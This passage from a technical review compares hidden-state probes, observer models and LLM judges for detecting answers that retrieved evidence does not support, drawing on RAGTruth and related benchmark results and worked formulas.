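If seven of ten answers give the membership fee as zero and three give it as £5, the entropy is 0.61. If all ten agree, it is 0. Kossen and colleagues divided the questions into high-entropy and low-entropy classes and fitted a logistic regression to predict the class from the hidden states of a single answer. They read the state either at the last token of the prompt, before the model wrote anything, or at the second-last token, just before the end-of-answer marker. These probes need no correctness labels for training, and on unfamiliar datasets they detected wrong answers better than probes trained on such labels.

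However, a model's uncertainty only partly indicates whether its claims are grounded in the passage. If a model adds "Membership is free" every time it answers, the entropy for that claim is zero, whether or not the passage supports it.

### Building a grounding probe step by step

Rathmayr and colleagues trained their probe to predict support by the supplied evidence. Their recipe has eight steps:

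1. Collect labeled answers. They used the 15,090 training answers in RAGTruth and gave an answer the label 1 if annotators had marked any part of it as unsupported.
2. Run each answer through a model. The input contains the passages, the question, a "Response:" marker and the answer. The model makes one forward pass and writes nothing.
3. Choose a layer and keep only the hidden states of the answer's tokens. A token's state depends only on the text up to that token, so the states for the passages and question are the same whatever answer follows.
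4. Pool these states by averaging them into one vector of 2,048 to 5,120 numbers, depending on the model.
5. Standardize the vector by subtracting each number's mean over the training answers and dividing by its standard deviation.
6. Reduce the vector to 512 numbers with principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which the training vectors vary most.
7. Fit a logistic regression to the reduced vectors and their labels.
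8. Set a threshold above which an answer counts as unsupported.

For an answer with n tokens, whose hidden states at the chosen layer are h_1 to h_n, the calculation is

h = (1/n) Σ h_t

x = Wᵀ((h − μ)/s)

P(unsupported) = 1/(1 + e^−(w·x + b))

Here μ and s are the training means and standard deviations, W contains the 512 directions, and w and b are the fitted weights and constant.

For example, an answer might have three tokens whose hidden states each contain only two numbers: (2, 10), (4, 14) and (6, 12). Their average is (4, 12). If μ is (3, 10) and s is (1, 4), the standardized vector is (1, 0.5), which is short enough to use without reduction. With weights of 1.2 and −0.8 and b = −0.3, the weighted sum is 1.2 − 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.5, which gives a probability of 0.62. A threshold of 0.5 would flag this answer.

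On the RAGTruth test set, the probe had an AUROC of 0.879 with Qwen2.5 3B, 0.884 with Qwen2.5 7B, 0.888 with Llama 3.1 8B and 0.894 with Qwen2.5 14B. Its AUROC was lowest on summaries for all four models (0.770 to 0.838).

A threshold of 0.5 works poorly for models that seldom make errors, so an operator should choose one using labeled answers from their own assistant. The input format and numerical precision must also match those used to train the classifier. When Rathmayr and colleagues accidentally loaded a model at a different precision, AUROC fell by between 0.02 and 0.16.

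### Token positions and layers

The positions and layers were chosen in a smaller comparison, using cross-validation on 5,000 training answers. Its AUROCs are lower than the final results and comparable only with each other.

| Hidden states used | Qwen2.5 3B | Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen2.5 14B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average over the answer, chosen layer | 0.733 | 0.778 | 0.803 | 0.785 |
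| Average over the answer, final layer | 0.668 | 0.700 | 0.736 | 0.732 |
| Second-last token, its best layer | 0.632 | 0.655 | 0.703 | 0.685 |
| Last token of the prompt, its best layer | 0.524 | 0.523 | 0.522 | 0.523 |

A classifier trained on the hidden state at the last token of the prompt does little better than chance because the answer comes after that token. The state at the second-last token carries some information about support, but averaging the states over the answer scores 0.100 to 0.123 higher. One likely reason is that RAGTruth answers often contain several sentences, and a state at the end may retain little about an error near the start.

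Averaging can still dilute the signal from one invented detail, as in Bouke's sentence-level tests. Rathmayr and colleagues did not test a probe that scores each sentence and takes the highest score.

Using the final layer instead of the chosen one lowers performance by 0.054 to 0.078. The last layers mainly serve to predict the next token, so they may hold less information about the answer as a whole. The chosen layers were 50% to 58% of the way through the four models. For Llama 3.1 8B, the chosen layer was the earliest one tested, so an earlier one might work better.

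The best layer varies with the model and the task, so researchers need to search for it, using only the training data. In *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)*, for example, Mrykhin and Malykh (2026) found that the median best layers for detecting wrong answers in three Qwen3 models were 68% to 89% of the way through.

### Overfitting

A probe on the largest of these models has 5,120 weights to fit from 15,090 answers. With that much freedom, it can learn accidental features of its training examples. For Qwen2.5 14B, a probe without PCA had an AUROC of 0.9995 on its training answers but only 0.801 on the test set. This happened with the other models too:

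| Probe | Qwen2.5 3B | Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen2.5 14B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All numbers, default settings | 0.851 | 0.810 | 0.801 | 0.786 |
| Reduced to 512 numbers | 0.879 | 0.884 | 0.894 | 0.888 |

Without PCA, the smallest model appears to be the best choice, and accuracy falls as the Qwen models get larger. PCA reverses this order and shrinks the gap between training and test results from 0.087–0.202 to 0.009–0.013. The exact number of components matters little, since 256 and 1,024 gave nearly the same accuracy.

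A stronger penalty on large weights can also fix the overfitting, without PCA. Logistic regression usually includes such a penalty, but the default was too weak for the full-size probe. Rathmayr and colleagues tried 11 penalty strengths and used the training data to choose one. The full-size probe then had an AUROC of 0.886 to 0.900, slightly better than with PCA. They kept PCA because it needs no search and the gain was below 0.015, the minimum they had set in advance for making a change.

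Weak regularization may also have affected the results of Mrykhin and Malykh, who propose a more flexible probe. They insert a few trainable vectors into the model's input and train them along with the probe, leaving the model's weights unchanged. Five vectors of 4,096 numbers each, plus the probe, have 24,577 parameters in total. The method clearly beat an ordinary linear probe in eight of nine combinations of model and dataset, by 0.027 to 0.113 AUROC.

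However, that linear probe used the full hidden state and the default penalty, the combination that overfitted on RAGTruth. On two of the three datasets, its accuracy fell as the models grew, from 0.821 to 0.704 on mathematics problems. Overfitting could produce this pattern, so the advantage over a well-regularized probe may be smaller. The labels also recorded whether answers were correct, not whether evidence supported them.

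For detecting unsupported answers, the kind of label can matter more than the number of labels. Rathmayr and colleagues also trained probes on as many as 428,619 question-answering examples in which the model was given no passage. Each answer was labeled for correctness by whether it overlapped with a reference answer. On RAGTruth, these probes had an AUROC of only 0.642 to 0.723. They differed from the main probes in other ways too, including the lack of PCA, but they still scored 0.080 to 0.208 lower than full-size probes trained on RAGTruth's smaller set of support labels.

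### Observer models

The probe reads the hidden states of an observer model, so an operator can switch generators without refitting it, as long as the new generator's errors resemble those in the training data. When Rathmayr and colleagues left each of RAGTruth's six generators out of training in turn, AUROC fell by at most about 0.02. But all six generators date from 2023, so the test is weak evidence of how well the probe would detect the more fluent errors of current models.

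O'Neill and colleagues tested an observer in July 2025, over a year before Rathmayr and colleagues did. The observer read a news article or story, followed by a sentence that the text either did or did not support. Their probe used only the hidden state at the final full stop, which may be enough because the probe judges only one sentence.

O'Neill and colleagues' probe had an F1 of 0.99 on CNN/Daily Mail articles and 0.97 on BBC articles. A GPT-4.1 model wrote the supported test sentences under one prompt and the unsupported ones under another prompt that asked it to make up a detail. The two prompts may have led to differences in style that the probe could detect without comparing the sentence with the article. The researchers acknowledge that such artifacts could inflate the results.

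They also built ContraTales, a set of 2,000 short stories in which the last sentence may contradict an earlier fact. In one, a bald character goes for a haircut. With Gemma-2-9B as the observer, F1 fell to 0.75, while a measure of word overlap scored 0.66. The larger Gemma-2-27B reached 0.84. They then trained the 9B observer further on 1,000 consistent stories, without contradiction labels, and refitted the probe, which raised its F1 to 0.89.

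*Hallucination Detection via Activations of Open-Weight Proxy Analyzers* (Singh, Paudel and Roy, May 2026) describes another observer method. It calculates eighteen kinds of features, including the size of the hidden state at each layer, each head's attention to the source and the size of each feed-forward block's output, rather than using hidden states directly. A combination of several classifiers then uses these features, which total between 491 and 2,135 numbers per answer. Across seven observers with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters, the best AUROC on RAGTruth ranged from 0.814 to 0.837. Size made little difference, and Qwen2.5 0.5B (0.825) did slightly better than Llama 3 8B (0.819).

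The method does not rely on internal computations alone, because one of its eighteen features is the score of HHEM-2.1, a separate classifier that compares the texts. Singh and colleagues describe a stratified split of the answers rather than a split by source, so the training set probably included other models' answers to the test passages, which could have raised the test results. They also report similar accuracy for each of the six generators, but their data had no generator labels and the groups were artificial, so this comparison can't show whether the method works equally well on every generator.

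An observer can be more accurate than a probe on the generator's own states. Mrykhin and Malykh had three Qwen3 models and Gemma 3 12B read one another's answers to trivia questions. For most generators, the best detector was the largest model, Qwen3 32B, rather than the model that wrote the answer. The observer's capability seemed to matter more than access to the generator. But the study tested correctness, where a larger model benefits from knowing more facts, so a larger observer may help less with grounding. In the RAGTruth results, going from 3 billion to 14 billion parameters added only 0.015 AUROC.

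### Measuring the distance from answer to evidence

An ordinary probe reads a model that has seen the evidence but never compares the answer with the evidence directly. Yu, Xing and Han (2026), in *LatentAudit*, make that comparison explicit. They take the generator's hidden states at a middle layer and average them over the eight most distinctive words or word pieces in the answer. This gives a vector a. A separate embedding model turns the retrieved evidence into another vector, and a fitted linear map converts it into a vector e of the same length as a. The score is the Mahalanobis distance between them:

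D = √((a − e)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (a − e))

The covariance matrix Σ describes how much each number in the vectors varies and how the numbers vary together. Its inverse gives more weight to differences in directions that normally vary little. If the vectors have two uncorrelated numbers with variances of 9 and 0.25, a difference of (6, 0) gives a distance of √(36/9) = 2.0, while a difference of (3, 1) gives √(9/9 + 1/0.25) = 2.2. The (3, 1) answer is closer to the evidence in ordinary distance but gets the higher, and so more suspicious, score because the second number rarely differs by as much as 1.

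Yu and colleagues chose the threshold that gave the highest balanced accuracy on 200 labeled answers per dataset.

On PubMedQA, a set of questions about biomedical abstracts, the method had an AUROC of 0.942 with Llama-3-8B, close to that of GPT-4o as a judge. Averaging over eight tokens again beat using only the last token, which gave 0.884. Most of the method's accuracy depends on the fitted map, although the paper presents the method as needing almost no training. AUROC was 0.648 without any map and 0.778 with one fitted without supervision.

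Yu and colleagues created the unsupported examples themselves, so the results may not carry over to errors that generators make unprompted. They describe replacing the evidence with contradictory text in one part of the paper and changing a name in the answer in another, so it is unclear exactly what the main figures measure. In a further test, they made three unsupported versions of each of 400 supported examples per dataset. The distance separated contradictions from supported answers almost perfectly (0.986 to 0.998). When the evidence only partly supported the answer, the figure fell to 0.82–0.86 on HotpotQA, where questions require facts from two articles. The free-membership claim is closer to this harder case than to a contradiction.

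The number of errors depends on what "supported" means. In one example, the evidence mentions only that researchers evaluated a therapy in 100 patients, but the answer claims that the therapy reduces mortality. The method flagged this answer. The paper counts the flag as a false alarm, but it would be correct under RAGTruth's labeling rules.

The method also requires the generator's weights. For closed generators, Yu and colleagues suggest using a smaller open model instead, which would make the method an observer method, but they do not test this.

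### Flagging invented entities as the model writes

A probe can also score each token as the generator produces it. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (Obeso, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) uses this approach to flag invented names, dates and citations before an answer is complete.

The researchers prompted models to write long, detailed answers from memory. Claude 4 Sonnet then found the entities in each answer, searched the web for evidence and labeled each entity "supported", "not supported" or "insufficient information". The last two labels count as hallucinated. The labels depend on evidence from the web, not from a supplied passage. If most websites still give the library's old closing time, this procedure could label "6 p.m." as hallucinated even though the passage supports it. It could also label a real person as hallucinated if there is little about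 them online.

The labels contain a fair number of mistakes. A human annotator agreed with 84% of 50 sampled labels. The labeling procedure found 80.6% of 904 errors planted in texts and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the unchanged entities.

The probe applies the usual formula to each token's hidden state, which gives a probability p_i for token i. Training is harder because an entity can be longer than the error in it. In "born in 2002", only the last digits may be wrong, and a probe shouldn't have to give "born" a high score. Obeso and colleagues therefore combine two kinds of loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce:

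loss = (1 − ω) Σ_i c_i BCE(y_i, p_i) + ω Σ_s BCE(y_s, max p_i in s)

Binary cross-entropy (BCE) is −ln p for a label of 1 and −ln(1 − p) for a label of 0. The first sum covers all tokens, with c_i = 10 for tokens inside entities and 1 for the rest. The second sum covers all entities s and uses only the highest token score in each.

Suppose the tokens of an invented entity score 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9. Before weighting, the token losses are 2.30, 1.61 and 0.11, so training on them pushes all three scores up. The entity loss is only 0.11 because it depends only on the highest score. For a supported entity, a single high score makes the entity loss large. During training, ω rises from 0 to 1, shifting weight from the token losses to the entity loss, so the probe learns from every token at first and later mainly from the highest-scoring one.

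On long answers by Llama-3.3-70B, a linear probe had an AUROC of 0.867. Adding trainable LoRA weights to the model raised this to 0.905. Unlike a linear probe, LoRA can change what the generator writes. In tests on the smaller Llama-3.1-8B, a penalty for changing the next-token probabilities kept the model's behavior almost the same, and the probe had an AUROC of 0.890. On the 70B model, even the LoRA probe found only 72% of invented entities at a false-alarm rate of 10%, which Obeso and colleagues consider too unreliable for production use.

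Their probes also worked on the hidden states of a model reading another model's answers, with AUROC typically within 0.02 to 0.04 of its value on the model's own answers. The same design could detect unsupported claims if each span were labeled by comparing it with the supplied evidence, as in RAGTruth.

### Learning from a judge's labels

A researcher without human labels can train a probe on a judge's verdicts. The judge then has to run only during the preparation of the training data. *Weakly Supervised Distillation of Hallucination Signals into Transformer Representations* (Salehmohamed, Thakkar and colleagues, 2026) tested this with Llama-2-7B's answers to questions about Wikipedia passages. Some questions had no answer in the passage, so the correct response was to decline.

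Mistral-7B-Instruct judged whether the passage supported each answer. The researchers also made an automatic label by checking whether the answer contained a reference answer or was similar to one in meaning. They stored both labels but trained the main probes on Mistral's verdicts alone. For each answer, they kept the hidden states of up to 96 tokens at all 32 layers, about 12.6 million numbers. Five neural networks combined these numbers in different ways, with the following results on 5,000 test answers:

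| How the probe combines the hidden states | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Averages over all layers and tokens | 0.744 |
| Averages over tokens, then scores each layer | 0.807 |
| Uses attention across layers at each token, then across tokens | 0.829 |
| Uses attention across all layers and tokens at once | 0.849 |
| Uses attention within each layer, then across layers | 0.858 |

The test labels also came from Mistral, so these figures measure how well the probes predict a small judge model's verdicts. Mistral's verdicts differed from the automatic labels most often on answers that were close to a reference answer but went beyond the passage. Such answers are difficult for a grounding detector, and people would need to check a sample of them to find out what the probes had learned.

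The advantage of the larger networks is also hard to interpret. Rathmayr and colleagues kept their probe linear because a linear probe can use only information that the hidden states already encode in a simple form, while a larger network can do some of the checking itself. A network with attention over 12.6 million numbers has a lot of capacity for this. Salehmohamed and colleagues did not include a linear probe on a single middle layer, so the lowest result, 0.744, may be due more to averaging across all 32 layers than to the limits of a simple probe.

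## Accuracy compared: where internal readouts win and where judges win

A probe can beat a judge for reasons that have little to do with hidden states. The probe may read a more capable model than the one acting as judge, or it may have been trained on thousands of labeled answers while the judge had only a prompt. Comparisons that use the same model for both detectors give the clearest evidence of whether reading hidden states improves detection.

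### One model read two ways

Rathmayr and colleagues compared each of their four probes with the same observer's verdict probability. On the RAGTruth test set, AUROCs ranged from 0.879 to 0.894 for the probes and from 0.418 to 0.728 for the verdict probabilities. The gap was smallest for Qwen2.5 14B, at 0.166 (95% interval 0.146 to 0.186), and largest for Llama 3.1 8B, at 0.470.

These judges were a weak baseline. Ranking the answers by length alone gives an AUROC of 0.664, about the same as the verdict of Qwen2.5 3B (0.661). All the judge figures come from one untuned prompt, so they are lower bounds. The judges also gained more from size than the probes did. From the 3B to the 14B Qwen model, the verdict's AUROC rose by 0.067 and the probe's by 0.015. The experiment shows that the hidden states hold information about whether an answer is supported that the models did not express in reply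 to this prompt, but it gives little evidence of how probes would compare with a good judge.

Gulati and Wunder tested some much better judges, though on mathematics errors rather than unsupported statements. The judge's score was again its verdict probability. The probe was a small neural network that read the outputs of 32 attention heads just before the verdict, trained on about 7,000 labeled solutions for each model and dataset. The table lists the judges from weakest to strongest.

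| Model and dataset | Judge's AUROC | Probe's AUROC | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, MATH | 0.696 | 0.865 | +0.169 (0.154 to 0.184) |
| Llama 3.1 8B, GSM8K | 0.697 | 0.813 | +0.116 (0.079 to 0.157) |
| Gemma 3 12B, MATH | 0.822 | 0.914 | +0.092 (0.077 to 0.107) |
| Qwen2.5 7B, MATH | 0.848 | 0.888 | +0.040 (0.030 to 0.050) |
| Gemma 3 12B, GSM8K | 0.848 | 0.879 | +0.030 (0.001 to 0.063) |
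| Qwen2.5 7B, GSM8K | 0.873 | 0.858 | −0.015 (−0.048 to 0.017) |

The probe's lead shrinks with each stronger judge and disappears with the strongest. This is partly arithmetic, because the judges' AUROCs vary more than the probes' do, so the difference mostly depends on the judge. Still, from a probe's 0.17 lead alone, a reader can mainly conclude that the judge was poor.

### Finding errors with a small review budget

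The probe's advantage looks different when reviewers can check only 5% of the answers. At that budget, it found more errors than the judge in all six settings, by 1.3 to 22.5 percentage points of recall, and every 95% interval excluded zero. Recall is hard to compare across these settings, though, because errors range from 6% to 49% of the answers. Converting the published recall figures into approximate counts makes the comparison easier:

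| Model and dataset | Answers checked | Errors found with the judge | Errors found with the probe | Gain in recall (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, MATH | 223 | 177 | 223 | 2.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, GSM8K | 65 | 28 | 53 | 10.7 |
| Gemma 3 12B, MATH | 244 | 179 | 228 | 5.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, MATH | 247 | 209 | 227 | 1.3 |
| Gemma 3 12B, GSM8K | 66 | 21 | 39 | 22.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, GSM8K | 66 | 33 | 43 | 9.3 |

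For Llama on MATH, the probe's 2.1-point gain over the judge is larger than it sounds. About half of Llama's 4,466 solutions were wrong, so a reviewer who checks 223 of them can find at most 10.1% of the errors. The probe reached that limit because virtually every solution it sent for review was wrong. With the judge's ranking, about 46 of the 223 checks would have gone to correct solutions.

For Qwen on GSM8K, the judge had a slightly higher AUROC, but the probe found about ten more errors among the 66 solutions it ranked most suspicious. The judge made up the difference further down the ranking. At a 10% budget, the probe was ahead in all six settings, but only four of the differences could be distinguished from chance. At 20%, Gulati and Wunder no longer found a clear difference between the two for Gemma and Qwen on GSM8K. On MATH, the probe stayed ahead at every budget they reported.

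No one has published the same calculation for unsupported answers, so we don't know whether a grounding probe would also do best at the top of the ranking. An operator can check with a few hundred labeled answers by counting the errors among the 5% that each detector ranks highest.

### Asking a more capable model

In *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring*, Tillman and Mossing (2025) ran a similar comparison at OpenAI on a version of GPT-4o. The tasks were detecting harassment and violence, classifying film reviews as positive or negative, and spotting wrong answers to SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The judge's score was the difference between its logits for "Yes" and "No". An ordinary probe read the hidden state at the last token of the text. A second probe, which they call a prompted probe, read the last hidden state after the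 model had processed both the text and a question such as "Does the passage contain violence?"

Asking the model directly was a strong baseline. Probes could beat it when they had enough labeled examples, and prompted probes needed the fewest. But adding 1 to 32 labeled examples to the judge's prompt did not help, and on the two moderation tasks, more examples tended to make the judge worse.

The probes' largest advantage was on SimpleQA. This task is less similar to detecting unsupported output than it first appears, because it involves no evidence and the model has to detect errors in its own memory. The questions were also designed to be hard for GPT-4o, and Tillman and Mossing kept only those for which five sampled answers were all correct or all wrong. A probe could therefore score well by learning which kinds of question GPT-4o gets wrong, without assessing the answer.

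They also think their judge figures are probably too low, because they put little effort into the prompt and did not let the model reason before answering. They did not formally test a fine-tuned judge, but they mention that a much smaller moderation model, fine-tuned on a different and larger dataset, matched or slightly exceeded their best methods on the moderation tasks.

### Fine-tuning reverses the result

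Parchiev and colleagues did include a fine-tuned judge, and they tested it on RAGTruth. They used Qwen3-4B as the model behind several probes, as an untrained judge, and as a judge fine-tuned with LoRA. These are the AUROCs by task:

| Detector | Question answering | Summarization | Data-to-text writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best probe on Qwen3-4B | 0.880 | 0.828 | 0.853 |
| Qwen3-4B as an untrained judge | 0.761 | 0.642 | 0.790 |
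| Qwen3-4B as a fine-tuned judge | 0.935 | 0.918 | 0.934 |
| GPT-5.4-mini as an untrained judge | 0.888 | 0.820 | 0.868 |

On every task, the best probe beat the untrained judge by 0.063 to 0.186 and lost to the fine-tuned judge by 0.055 to 0.090. The fine-tuned judge's F1 scores were also higher than the probe's, by 0.060 to 0.144. The comparison slightly favors the probes, because the table uses the most accurate of three probes for each task.

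Fine-tuning did not make every model accurate. The same team fine-tuned two text encoders much smaller than Qwen3-4B, ModernBERT-large and DeBERTa-v3-large. Their AUROCs were only 0.622 and 0.630 on summaries, and DeBERTa was below chance on data-to-text writing (0.490). When labels are available but the only practical judge is a small encoder, it may be better to use the labels to train a probe on a larger model.

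Whether a fine-tuned judge locates unsupported words better than a probe depends on the measure. On PsiloQA, the best probe and the fine-tuned judge had almost the same AUROC (0.760 and 0.758), but the judge's marked spans matched the human ones more closely. The average overlap with the human spans (the number of characters marked by both divided by the number marked by either) was 69% for the judge and 61% for the best probe.

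On SQuAD 2.0, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages, Parchiev and colleagues had Qwen3-4B write the answers so the probes could read the generator's own states. The order of the detectors stayed the same. The best probe had an AUROC of 0.784, above the untrained judge (0.636) but below the fine-tuned judge (0.870) and GPT-5.4-mini (0.846), which judged from the text alone.

On the same dataset, SQuAD 2.0, asking a model directly was more accurate than training a probe on its hidden states. Some of the questions have no answer in the passage, and a detector can try to recognize them before the generator writes anything. Qwen3-4B had an AUROC of 0.924 when asked, with no training for the task, while the best probe on its hidden states had 0.879. The dataset is public and dates from 2018, so Qwen3-4B may have seen it in training, which would have improved its verdicts. Even so, the result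 is evidence against a general rule that hidden states are more informative than answers. When a model is already good at a task, a probe trained on a limited set of labels can do worse than asking the model.

### Separate and stronger judges

Many operators would use a commercial model as the judge, so the two detectors would differ in both model and readout. In the RAGTruth results above, a commercial judge given no labels was about as accurate as a probe trained on thousands. The judge, GPT-5.4-mini, was ahead of the best 4B probe by 0.008 on question answering and 0.015 on data-to-text writing, and behind by 0.008 on summaries. With 900 test answers per task, differences this small could easily be chance.

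Another pair of results seems to favor the probe. Răduță, Velicu and colleagues (2026), in *Zero Hallucination, by Construction*, ran two commercial judges on all 2,700 RAGTruth test answers. Claude Haiku 4.5 had an AUROC of 0.846 and GPT-5.4-mini 0.843. The researchers work for FlowX.AI, which sells AI systems to businesses, but both judges outperformed the researchers' own rule-based check of answers against sources, which reached only 0.640. The probes of Rathmayr and colleagues scored 0.033 to 0.051 higher than these judges on the same test set.

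However, these figures pool all three tasks, which favors a probe that has learned from its training labels which task has the most unsupported answers. Averaging the AUROCs from the separate tasks removes this advantage. The most accurate probe scores 0.858, 0.838 and 0.880, an average of 0.859. GPT-5.4-mini also averages 0.859 across the three tasks in the tests by Parchiev and colleagues.

The exact match is a coincidence, and the two commercial-judge studies used different prompts, which may also explain part of the pooled gap. Still, these numbers give little support for the claim that a good probe is more accurate than a mid-priced commercial judge on RAGTruth. Neither Claude Haiku 4.5 nor GPT-5.4-mini is its company's strongest model, and a stronger judge could well be more accurate than the probe.

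### A near-tie that does not add up

Yu and colleagues report that their distance measure almost matches GPT-4o as a judge on biomedical questions, with an AUROC of 0.942 against 0.948. They say the judge replies "supported" or "unsupported", and half of their test answers are unsupported. Readers can use these details to check the judge's figures against each other.

Since the AUROC of a yes-or-no detector is ½(t + s), where t is the share of unsupported answers it flags and s the share of supported answers it passes, 0.948 means that t + s = 1.896. With equal numbers of supported and unsupported answers,

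F1 = 2t / (2t + (1 − t) + (1 − s)) = 2t / (2t + 0.104)

Neither t nor s can exceed 1, so t must lie between 0.896 and 1, which puts F1 between 0.945 and 0.951. But the reported F1 is 0.881, which would require an AUROC between 0.865 and 0.894.

The two figures could both be right only if Yu and colleagues scored GPT-4o by a probability instead of the verdict they describe, and used a poor threshold for F1. The paper's main results also conflict with an appendix. The main results give GPT-4o AUROCs of 0.948, 0.945 and 0.940 on answers from three generators, but the appendix gives 0.948 for all five generators tested, including those three.

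If the F1 scores are correct, GPT-4o was slightly better at yes-or-no decisions (0.881 against 0.869). If the judge's true AUROC was below 0.9, the distance measure ranked answers better, but partly because it had a continuous score and the judge did not. Yu and colleagues report no GPT-4o result for their harder test with partial evidence, so the comparison provides little evidence of how well the two methods detect additions.

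### How a weak baseline changes the conclusion

Researchers who introduce an internal readout usually include a judge for comparison, but they have little incentive to optimize it. A common choice is P(True), which asks a model whether an answer is true and uses the probability of "True" as the score. On Llama-2-7B's RAGTruth answers, ReDeEP reported an AUROC of 0.709 for P(True), while LUMINA, by Yeh and colleagues, reported 0.520, barely better than guessing.

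ReDeEP's score hardly changed between the two sets of experiments (0.746 and 0.727), so its lead over P(True) grew from 0.037 to 0.207 almost entirely because P(True) did worse. The AUROC of RefChecker, a claim checker, also fell, from 0.691 to 0.587 on Llama-2-7B's answers and from 0.786 to 0.636 on Llama-2-13B's.

The choice of generator can matter as much as the implementation. In LUMINA's results, P(True) trailed the new method by 0.245 on Llama-2-7B's answers but by 0.016 on Mistral-7B's (0.753 against 0.769). A reader who saw results for only one generator could conclude that asking a model is nearly useless (Llama-2-7B) or that the internal readout adds almost nothing (Mistral-7B).

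A judge baseline is informative only if the researchers have tried to make it good, for example by testing several prompts on a separate set of answers.

### Why a hidden state can hold more than the verdict

When a probe does beat the verdict of the same model, part of the reason follows from how the verdict is calculated. Suppose "yes" and "no" are single tokens. Let x be the model's final vector at the position of the verdict, and let w_yes and w_no be the columns of the unembedding matrix for the two tokens. Their logits are w_yes · x and w_no · x, and the verdict probability simplifies to

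p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w_yes − w_no)·x)

This is the formula for a logistic-regression probe with weights w_yes − w_no and a constant of zero. The verdict probability is in effect a linear probe on the final vector, with weights that come from the model's general training instead of from labeled answers. A trained probe on the same vector could use these weights too, so with enough labels it should do at least as well as the verdict. It will do better if other weights separate the answers more clearly.

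Suppose a supported answer has the final vector (1, 2) and an unsupported one has (1, −2). If w_yes − w_no is (1, 0), the verdict probability is 0.73 for both. A probe trained to detect support, with weights (0, 1), gives 0.88 for the supported answer and 0.12 for the unsupported one. The vectors differ only in their second coordinate, which the probe uses and the verdict ignores.

This explains how a gap can arise, but not why information about support would lie outside the direction that determines the verdict. Researchers have offered several explanations, and more than one may be right.

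One possible explanation for the gap is that the prompt fails to bring out what the model could report. Tillman and Mossing suggest that asking about a concept makes the model gather information about it at the last token, which would explain why their prompted probes needed fewer labels than ordinary ones. If the prompt is the problem, a better question should improve the verdict and narrow the gap.

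Another possible explanation is that signs of an invented detail are present where the detail occurs but get lost before the model gives its verdict. The probes of Rathmayr and colleagues lost accuracy when they read a single position or the final layer, and a verdict comes from the final layer at a single position. If information is lost this way, even a very good prompt might not close the gap completely.

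Gulati and Wunder raise the possibility that a probe trained on correctness labels may only be measuring the model's own estimate of an answer, more precisely than the model's verdict does. This could happen because that estimate usually matches the label. Such a probe would rank doubtful answers better but would still miss wrong answers that the model rates as correct with high confidence. Distinguishing it from a probe that recognizes errors independently requires answers on which the model's estimate and the label disagree, and Gulati and Wunder did not test any.

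A general bias against answering "yes", like that of Qwen2.5 3B, cannot explain the gap in AUROC, because AUROC depends only on how the answers are ranked. Subtracting the same amount from every "yes" logit would not change that ranking.

The extra information is also not always easy to extract. Gulati and Wunder compared their neural-network probe with a linear probe, logistic regression, on the same kind of attention-head outputs. With each at its best settings, the neural network scored 0.054 to 0.156 AUROC higher. The two also differed in other ways, including how they handled the rarer class, so the neural network's extra flexibility may not fully explain the gap. The neural network led the strongest judges by at most 0.040, so a linear probe would probably have lost to them.

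### How much of the gap may come from labels

A simpler explanation is that the probe's training labels reflect the test's definition of an error, which the judge isn't given. For instance, RAGTruth has a rule on empty fields in restaurant records. A probe trained on RAGTruth's labels can learn that rule, but a short prompt about support doesn't mention it.

Text classifiers trained on the same labels suggest that this matters a good deal. The larger version of LettuceDetect beat the best judge tested by Rathmayr and colleagues by 0.136 AUROC and trailed their best probe by only 0.030, although the probe reads a far larger model. The probe's advantage came mostly from summaries, where it led by 0.092, while on data-to-text writing it trailed by 0.017.

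A classifier trained on labeled examples can beat a weak judge even when it uses very crude features. Gulati and Wunder trained a classifier on seven surface features of a solution, such as its length, its number of digits and the size of its final number. On Llama's MATH solutions, the classifier had an AUROC of 0.771 and the judge had 0.696, even though the classifier was trained on a different dataset.

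Without the right training labels, a probe can do worse than the model's own verdict. When Rathmayr and colleagues trained probes on correctness labels instead, the probe had an AUROC of 0.642 on Qwen2.5 3B and 0.662 on the 14B model, below the same models' untrained verdicts of 0.661 and 0.728. On Llama 3.1 8B, the probe still did much better than the verdict (0.706 against 0.418), but that verdict was worse than guessing. These probes differed from the main ones in other ways, so the labels may not account for the whole drop.

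However, labels are unlikely to be the full explanation. In Parchiev and colleagues' tests, probes on Qwen3-4B beat the better of the two fine-tuned encoders by 0.057 to 0.198 on every RAGTruth task. The encoders were also trained on labels, so the larger model's hidden states must have contributed something the encoders could not learn from those labels. The fine-tuned judge's success does not isolate the effect of labels either, because LoRA changes how the model processes the text, while a probe can only use what is already in the hidden states.

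A cleaner test would train a classifier on the judge's outputs, as was done with the hidden states. Fitting a logistic regression to the verdict probability alone would not change the AUROC, because it would rescale the scores without reordering them. Gulati and Wunder propose adding other outputs, including simple text statistics, the likelihood of the solution and a measure of semantic uncertainty, and training the same classifier on them with the same labels, but they did not run this test. Until someone does, it is reasonable to attribute much of the advantage over untrained judges to labels, but not to say exactly how much.

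### The conditions that decide the outcome

These studies disagree mostly because their judges differ in strength and their supplies of labels differ. A probe trained on thousands of labels from the same task usually beats a small judge model that hasn't been fine-tuned, and is about as accurate as a mid-priced commercial judge. A capable judge fine-tuned on those same labels is more accurate than the probe. Without suitable labels, there is little reason to expect a probe to beat a judge.

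In the mathematics experiments, the probe has the advantage when the review budget is tight, even over a judge with an equal or higher AUROC. This finding has not yet been repeated for unsupported answers. The table lists each detector's AUROC in the main comparisons.

| Comparison | Judge trained on labels? | Internal readout | Judge | More accurate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same model, RAGTruth pooled (Rathmayr and colleagues) | No | 0.879–0.894 | 0.418–0.728 | Readout |
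| Same model, mathematics errors (Gulati and Wunder) | No | 0.813–0.914 | 0.696–0.873 | Readout in five of six settings; no clear difference in the other |
| Same 4B model, RAGTruth by task (Parchiev and colleagues) | No | 0.828–0.880 | 0.642–0.790 | Readout |
| Same 4B model, RAGTruth by task (Parchiev and colleagues) | Yes | 0.828–0.880 | 0.918–0.935 | Judge |
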